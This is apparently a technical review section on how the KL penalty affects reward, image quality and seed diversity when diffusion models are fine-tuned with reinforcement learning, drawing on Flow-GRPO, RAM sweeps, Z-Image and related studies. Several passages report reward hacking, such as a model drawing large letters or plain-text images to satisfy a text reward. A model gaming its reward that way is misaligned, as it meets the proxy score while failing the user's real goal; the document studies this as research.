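The KL penalty affects three things that researchers measure separately: the reward, the quality of single images, and the variety between seeds. In the fullest experiments on image models, the penalty lengthens training and sometimes lowers the reward a little, but single images mostly score better with it than without it. It also preserves some variety, though far from all of it. The usual summary, that the penalty gives up a little quality in return for better diversity and less overfitting to the reward, doesn't separate these effects.

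The first tests were small, and *DPOK* compared training with and without the penalty on only one prompt. Images from *PRDP* (2024), which builds the penalty into its training target, continued to match their prompts when those from an unpenalised method no longer did. But the two methods also used different training algorithms, so the penalty may not explain the whole difference.

### Three rewards, with and without the penalty

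Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind DRIFT, made a much fuller comparison in *Flow-GRPO*. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on each of three rewards, once with a KL penalty and once without.

The GenEval reward gives partial credit. If a prompt specifies four giraffes and the image shows three, the reward is 1 − 1/4, or 0.75. The text reward is based on the number of character edits needed to correct the lettering, so a sign with two wrong letters out of ten scores 0.8. The team set β to 0.04 for these two rewards and 0.01 for the third, PickScore, aiming to keep the divergence from the original model small and nearly constant during training.

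The table gives the reward on test prompts and four held-out scores on DrawBench prompts.

| Training reward and penalty | Reward reached | DeQA | ImageReward | UnifiedReward | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | – | 4.07 | 0.87 | 3.33 | 5.39 |
| GenEval, no penalty | 0.95 (from 0.63) | 2.77 | 0.44 | 2.94 | 4.93 |
| GenEval, with penalty | 0.95 | 4.01 | 1.03 | 3.51 | 5.25 |
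| Text, no penalty | 0.93 (from 0.59) | 3.66 | 0.58 | 3.15 | 5.13 |
| Text, with penalty | 0.92 | 4.06 | 0.95 | 3.42 | 5.32 |
| PickScore, no penalty | 23.41 (from 21.72) | 4.16 | 1.24 | 3.57 | 6.15 |
| PickScore, with penalty | 23.31 | 4.22 | 1.28 | 3.66 | 5.92 |

For GenEval and text, image quality was better with the KL penalty than without it, contrary to the usual summary. Neither reward measures image quality, and without the penalty all four held-out scores fell well below the untuned model's. With the penalty, DeQA and the aesthetic score fell only slightly, and ImageReward and UnifiedReward rose. The penalty lowered text accuracy by 0.01 and did not lower the GenEval score.

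The PickScore runs come closer to the usual summary. The penalised model's reward was 0.10 lower than the unpenalised model's, so it kept 94 per cent of the gain. PickScore uses the function σ to convert the reward gap between two images into a predicted preference. For a gap of 0.10, the predicted preference for the unpenalised model's image is about 52.5 per cent. The penalised model's reward was 1.59 higher than the untuned model's, which gives a predicted preference of about 83 per cent for the penalised model's image.

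Whether the penalty lowered quality here depends on the metric. With the penalty, the aesthetic score was lower (5.92 against 6.15), but DeQA, ImageReward and UnifiedReward were slightly higher. The aesthetic score is the least reliable of the four, because in Hong and colleagues' test it gave the higher score to visibly flawed pictures more often than to clean ones. A model trained without the penalty could raise its aesthetic score by adding the gloss that this metric rewards.

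The differences among the other three scores may be noise, since the table has one result per configuration. When Passaro and colleagues repeated their text-rendering runs with three training seeds, ImageReward on DrawBench had a standard deviation of 0.02 to 0.13, depending on β. The gap of 0.04 between Flow-GRPO's two PickScore models is well within that range, but the gaps of 0.59 and 0.37 on the other two tasks exceed it.

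### How much variety survives

Liu and colleagues report that without the KL penalty, the model trained on PickScore converged on a single style and produced nearly identical pictures from different seeds, and that the penalty prevented this. They support this with sample images but no diversity score, and the scores in the table do not reflect the collapse.

For Flow-GRPO, the earlier comparison of algorithms used the checkpoint that the team released for the GenEval task, which had a diversity of 0.155, against 0.302 for the untuned model. Passaro and colleagues also measured both models on DrawBench prompts, where the diversity was 0.189 for the checkpoint and 0.274 for the untuned model. The checkpoint was almost certainly trained with the KL penalty, because its ImageReward on DrawBench was 1.01, and the Flow-GRPO paper reports 1.03 with the penalty and 0.44 without it.

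So a model whose image quality had barely changed had lost about half its variety on the kind of prompt it was trained on, and almost a third on other prompts. A penalty strong enough to protect quality may therefore still let the model lose much of its variety. The sample images don't contradict this, since they show diversity for the PickScore reward and a different β. Measuring the unpenalised GenEval model the same way would show how much worse the loss could have been.

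### Raising β at equal reward

The clearest measurements of β's effect come from a sweep by Passaro and colleagues with RAM, under their equal-reward protocol. Their β values start at 1 and can't be compared with Flow-GRPO's 0.04, because RAM scales the reward signal differently. The sweep has no run without a penalty, so it only compares weaker penalties with stronger ones.

| Task and β | Diversity | Drift (FID) | Training steps |
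|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval at 0.95, untuned model | 0.302 | – | – |
| β = 1 | 0.163 ± 0.021 | 133 ± 16 | 157 ± 55 |
| β = 2 | 0.170 ± 0.009 | 117 ± 2 | 143 ± 15 |
| β = 3 | 0.184 ± 0.006 | 113 ± 3 | 187 ± 21 |
| Text at 0.96, untuned model | 0.258 | – | – |
| β = 2 | 0.128 ± 0.010 | 219 ± 24 | 67 ± 12 |
| β = 4 | 0.185 ± 0.004 | 138 ± 7 | 123 ± 15 |
| β = 5 | 0.192 ± 0.005 | 137 ± 5 | 137 ± 6 |

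On GenEval, raising β from 1 to 3 recovered only 15 per cent of the lost diversity and took about 19 per cent longer. The gain of 0.021 counts as a tie under the team's rule because it is no larger than the standard deviation at β = 1. The gain from β = 2 to β = 3 is smaller but does not count as a tie, because those runs varied less.

The effect on text rendering was much larger. Raising β from 2 to 5 recovered about half of the lost diversity and cut drift by more than a third, but doubled the training time. Raising β to only 4 gave nearly all of that improvement.

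Stronger penalties did not lower the held-out quality scores at these rewards. On the text prompts, ImageReward was 0.55 at β = 2 and 1.04 at β = 5, compared with 1.00 for the untuned model. PickScore on the GenEval prompts rose slightly with each increase in β, from 0.872 to 0.880 to 0.884 on the scale the team uses. This is the best support for the claim that the penalty reduces overfitting, because the held-out scores changed while the training reward stayed the same.

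The diversity figures also depend on the prompts. On DrawBench prompts, the models trained to render text had almost the same diversity at β = 2 as at β = 5 (0.245 and 0.252, against 0.274 for the untuned model). Their diversity collapsed mainly on prompts like those used in training, which all asked for a sign with particular words on it. A team that tests diversity only on general prompts could miss most of this collapse and would also conclude that β hardly matters.

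A large enough β stops the model from reaching the target reward. At β = 4 on GenEval, not every run reached 0.95, and each peaked between steps 170 and 240 before declining. Only β = 2 reached the higher target of 0.96 with every seed. On text, single runs at β = 8 and β = 12 levelled off at 0.950 and 0.923. The β = 12 run still kept about nine-tenths of the possible gain, so a developer who can accept slightly less accurate lettering can choose from a much wider range of β values than the 0.96 target suggests.

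The boundary isn't sharp, though. On text, not every seed reached 0.96 at β = 3, but every seed did at β = 4 and β = 5. Too strong a penalty can't explain the failure at β = 3, since the stronger penalties succeeded. One unlucky run out of three seeds is enough to disqualify a setting.

Weak penalties made the results less repeatable. On GenEval, drift at β = 1 varied between seeds three to ten times as much as at β = 2 or 3, depending on the measure. The three runs reached 0.95 after 100, 160 and 210 steps. One text run at β = 1 peaked and then collapsed. Most people train a model only once, so this variation would matter to them at least as much as the averages.

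### When a stronger penalty makes pictures worse

Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Pretrained CFG Structure in RL for Diffusion Models*, however, found no consistent improvement from a stronger KL penalty when they trained another open model, Z-Image, on four rewards. The table shows the change in results from a KL weight of 0.0001 to one of 0.01, the two weights they report. DPG-Bench measures how well images match detailed prompts.

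| Training reward | Reward reached | DeQA | DPG-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 0.938 → 0.952 | 3.24 → 3.17 | 79.8 → 83.3 |
| PickScore | 0.842 → 0.830 | 3.71 → 3.47 | 82.8 → 82.2 |
| HPSv2.1 | 0.377 → 0.350 | 4.05 → 3.38 | 80.4 → 82.8 |
| PickScore, HPSv2.1 and CLIPScore | 1.456 → 1.407 | 3.87 → 3.51 | 85.8 → 85.7 |

The usual summary does fit here. The stronger penalty lowered DeQA in all four settings and the reward in three of them, while prompt match improved in two and barely changed in the other two. The team did not measure diversity, so we can't tell whether the stronger penalty preserved more of it. DeQA is also a questionable measure of artefacts, since it did no better than chance on Hong and colleagues' pairs. But CLIP-IQA, which the team used to measure sharpness, fell in all four settings too.

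The reference model is a likely reason for the difference. The Z-Image runs used no classifier-free guidance, and without it the original Z-Image produces poor images, with a DeQA score of 3.02, compared with 3.92 at a guidance strength of 5. A KL penalty towards the unguided model keeps the fine-tuned model close to those poor images, and in every row of the table DeQA moves towards 3.02 as the penalty grows.

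Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*, describe the same problem and change the reference to fix it. Their penalty is

$$\beta\,\big\|v_\theta(x_t)-v_{\text{ref}}^{\text{guided}}(x_t)\big\|^2$$

where $v_\theta$ is the fine-tuned model's prediction and $v_{\text{ref}}^{\text{guided}}$ is the original model's prediction with guidance applied. If the reward had no effect, this training would simply teach the model to imitate its guided self. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, their method reached 0.93 on GenEval and slightly raised the aesthetic score on DrawBench, from 5.39 to 5.44. In their test of different weights, a smaller β trained faster and a larger one usually gave better-looking pictures, judging from reward curves and sample images.

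The same paper shows that guidance could easily be mistaken for an effect of the penalty. When Zhu and colleagues trained with AWM on the text reward, ImageReward on DrawBench was −0.64 without guidance and 0.96 with it, at almost the same text accuracy (0.97 and 0.96). That difference is about four times the one the penalty made in Flow-GRPO's text runs. Comparing a paper that used both a penalty and guidance with one that used neither therefore provides very little evidence about the effect of β.

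There is another reason for the Z-Image result, which has to do with direction. The KL penalty depends only on how far the model's prediction has moved from the reference, so a helpful change and a harmful change of the same size cost the same. Zheng and colleagues compared the change that training made with the change that guidance would have made:

$$\alpha=\frac{\langle\Delta_{\text{learn}},\Delta_{\text{guide}}\rangle}{\|\Delta_{\text{guide}}\|^2}$$

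Here $\Delta_{\text{learn}}$ is the fine-tuned model's prediction minus the original's, and $\Delta_{\text{guide}}$ is the guided prediction minus the unguided one. A positive α means training has moved the model partly in the direction of guidance, and a negative α means it has moved the other way. With the weaker penalty, α ended at about −0.17 for three of the rewards and −0.30 for HPSv2.1.

The team then took a model trained on GenEval and, during image generation, rotated the learned change towards the guidance direction without altering its length. The pictures became clearer and matched their prompts better, but the reward fell. The length of the change can't explain these effects, because it stayed the same. This experiment is more persuasive than the correlation between α and quality over training, because the team intervened on the direction.

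The result doesn't hold for every model. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, α stayed positive throughout ordinary training, and the team found less to improve. Flow-GRPO and the RAM sweep both used that model, which may be part of why the penalty looks better in their results. Jena and colleagues also found that the best weight varied widely between models, so a β copied from a paper about a different generator is only a starting point for a new sweep.

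### Would stopping early do the same job?

A model drifts further from its reference as training goes on, so stopping sooner also limits drift, and it takes less compute than a KL penalty. This raises the question of whether the penalty has any benefit that early stopping lacks.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) tested the KL penalty on language models trained against a proxy reward, with a larger "gold" reward model judging the answers in place of people. At a given KL distance from the reference model, the penalty raised the proxy reward but brought no measurable gain in gold score. In effect, it was a way of stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on the training settings.

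Liu and colleagues claim the opposite for images, because with more training the penalised model reached the same reward as the unpenalised one, with better quality. In their GenEval runs, both models reached 0.95, but the DeQA score was 4.01 with the penalty and 2.77 without it. However, if the unpenalised run reached 0.95 some time before its final checkpoint, an earlier checkpoint might have had the same reward and much better pictures. A fair test of early stopping would use the first checkpoint from that run to reach the target reward.

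The RAM results of Passaro and colleagues provide that test, at least between weak and strong penalties. At the same reward, diversity and drift clearly differ with β on text, and they differ in the same direction but much less on GenEval. These differences would not appear if β changed only how quickly a model moves along a fixed path.

Early stopping also comes too late to preserve most of the diversity. At β = 1 on GenEval, diversity fell from 0.302 to 0.179 within the first 30 steps. That is almost nine-tenths of the loss measured at a reward of 0.95, which no run at that β reached before step 100. With the stronger penalty of β = 3, models had a diversity of 0.184 when they reached 0.95, about the same as the β = 1 models had after 30 steps.

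A developer who used ImageReward to decide when to stop training would have had no warning, because the score on the same prompts rose from 0.84 to 1.12 during those 30 steps and kept rising afterwards.

These results are compatible with those of Gao and colleagues, who also found that a penalised model got more proxy reward at a given distance, or equivalently, less distance at a given proxy reward, but they denied that the extra proxy reward was worth anything. The same may well be true for images when the proxy is a learned preference score such as PickScore. Text accuracy is different because a correctly spelled sign is most of what the user asked for, even if the model games the score a little by making the letters large. More proxy reward at the same distance is a real gain when the proxy is close to the real goal.

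Gao and colleagues also judged answers one at a time, so their result doesn't cover variety. Researchers could repeat the test on images by saving checkpoints throughout training at several values of β and plotting human preference against drift. If all the points fell on one curve, early stopping would work as well as the penalty, at least for the quality of single images. The published RAM tables have only one or two points for each β, too few to draw these curves.

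Models trained with a KL penalty still need monitoring for reward hacking, because Liu and colleagues note that theirs hacked the reward on certain prompts. The penalty can also become less effective if the reference model changes during training. Many fast training methods compare the model with a recent copy of itself, and Zhu and colleagues tested how quickly that copy should be updated. Fast updates sped up training, but the divergence from the original model became large and unstable. The model ended up producing pictures of plain text on flat backgrounds, which satisfied only the text reward. Their method therefore keeps a second penalty, tied to the original model, alongside the one tied to the recent copy.

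### What people have judged

None of the human studies described earlier directly compared outputs from the same method with and without the penalty. The closest is the vote by Ye and colleagues, in which Flow-GRPO's videos lost to the untuned model's by 80 percentage points at β = 0.001 and by 34 points at β = 0.01. The tenfold stronger penalty therefore seems to have made the loss much smaller, though voters still preferred the untuned model's videos.

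That comparison came after equal training, so the weakly penalised model had probably optimised the reward further. DanceGRPO, which has no penalty, lost by only 26 points. Either its shared starting noise helped a lot, or the ordering is weaker evidence about β than it appears.

A direct study would need far more comparisons to detect a difference in quality than a difference in variety. If people would choose Flow-GRPO's unpenalised model 52.5 per cent of the time, as PickScore predicts, a study would need about 3,100 independent comparisons to detect the difference. Given the held-out scores, raters could easily prefer the penalised model instead. To judge variety, raters could compare grids of four images generated from different seeds. If the unpenalised model draws nearly the same picture from every seed, a few dozen prompts should be enough.

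### Other ways to keep quality or variety

Some methods keep the penalty but apply it unevenly. Zhu and colleagues multiply β by the image's reward, on a scale from 0 to 1. An image with a text accuracy of 0.2 gets a fifth of the full penalty, so the model can make large corrections where it is failing. Images that already score well get nearly all of it, which is meant to stop the model from exploiting flaws in the reward. According to the team's curves and sample images, training became faster with little visible loss of quality.

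He and colleagues' method, GARDO, penalises only images whose rewards look unreliable, and gives a bonus to good images that differ from others in their group. The selective penalty fits their view that learned rewards fail on images unlike their training data, since a change whose reward can be trusted does not need to be held back.

In the Z-Image experiments, however, GARDO did much worse than the ordinary weak penalty. Zheng and colleagues report a GenEval reward of 0.758 for GARDO, against 0.938 for the weak penalty. GARDO also scored lower on the other three rewards, and its DeQA score was lower in three of the four settings. A rival team ran these experiments, and the unguided reference model would have hurt GARDO as much as any other penalty. The results still suggest that a selective penalty may need retuning for each generator.

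DDRL did somewhat better in the same comparison. Its rewards were 2 to 12 per cent lower than those of the weak KL penalty across the four settings, and its DeQA scores were higher in two and lower in two. The team trained it on images from Qwen-Image-2, a different generator, so this version of DDRL pulled the model towards that generator's images rather than Z-Image's own.

The remedy that Zheng and colleagues propose adds a second term to the KL penalty, to encourage changes in the direction of guidance:

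1. The model predicts a clean image from a noisy one.
2. The program adds fresh noise to that prediction.
3. A frozen copy of the original model denoises the result twice, once with the prompt and once without it.
4. The difference between the two outputs shows which way the prompt moves the picture. The program scales it to a standard size.
5. Training nudges the model's prediction in that direction.

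With this term, DeQA rose to between 4.33 and 4.46, compared with 3.24 to 4.05 for the weak KL penalty alone. The reward was higher on GenEval and at most 3 per cent lower elsewhere. Some of the improvement may be exaggerated sharpness. The team measures clarity partly by the amount of fine contrast in an image, which noise and over-sharpening also raise. Two of its models scored 1,919 and 2,063 on this measure, compared with 1,279 for the original model at a guidance strength of 5.

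The more serious doubt is whether this term reduces variety. McAllister and colleagues found that stronger guidance lowers diversity, and this term trains something like guidance into the model. It might restore the quality that a KL penalty fails to protect but make pictures for the same prompt more alike. The published scores can't rule that out, because they all measure images individually.

There is better evidence for rewarding variety directly. The distributional bonuses that Passaro and colleagues add to the KL penalty raised diversity on both text rendering and GenEval. The table shows the text-rendering results at a reward of 0.96, with training time relative to β = 2.

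| Method | Diversity | Drift (FID) | ImageReward | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, β = 4 | 0.185 | 138 | 1.06 | 1.85 |
| KL penalty, β = 5 | 0.192 | 137 | 1.04 | 2.05 |
| β = 4 and MMD bonus | 0.197 | 125 | 1.06 | 2.50 |
| β = 4 and Fréchet bonus | 0.213 | 121 | 1.10 | 2.70 |
| β = 5 and DreamSim bonus | 0.224 | 136 | 1.01 | 2.08 |

The DreamSim bonus raised variety more than any increase in β that still reached the target, and it took almost no extra time. ImageReward and PickScore were a little lower than with the penalty alone, but within about one standard deviation. The other two bonuses also pull images towards the original model's, so they reduced drift more but acted like an additional penalty. With either of them, β = 5 no longer reached the target with every seed, so the team had to lower β to 4.

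Each bonus also has its own weight, and the team used different weights for the two tasks. The team acknowledges that this weight has to be tuned together with β. Having two settings to tune, rather than the plain penalty's one, gives the combination more chances to do well.

Training on more rewards doesn't seem to preserve diversity. Passaro and colleagues compared a DiffusionNFT model trained on GenEval alone with one trained on GenEval plus PickScore and similar preference scores. The multi-reward model had much higher preference scores, but its diversity was slightly lower on GenEval prompts (0.102 against 0.109) and clearly lower on DrawBench (0.106 against 0.143). They sampled the multi-reward model at a guidance strength of 1.0 and the GenEval-only model at 4.5. Weaker guidance normally increases diversity, so the gap might have been wider at equal settings.

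AIG, the sampling method by Jena and colleagues, avoids having to choose β by restoring variety when the model generates images. A developer can adjust how sampling shifts from the original model to the tuned one after training, and can choose differently for different users, whereas changing β requires retraining. However, both models have to be available whenever someone generates an image. AIG also can't undo a fault that the tuned model introduces in the late steps, such as a garish palette, so it suits models whose main problem is that every seed gives the same composition.
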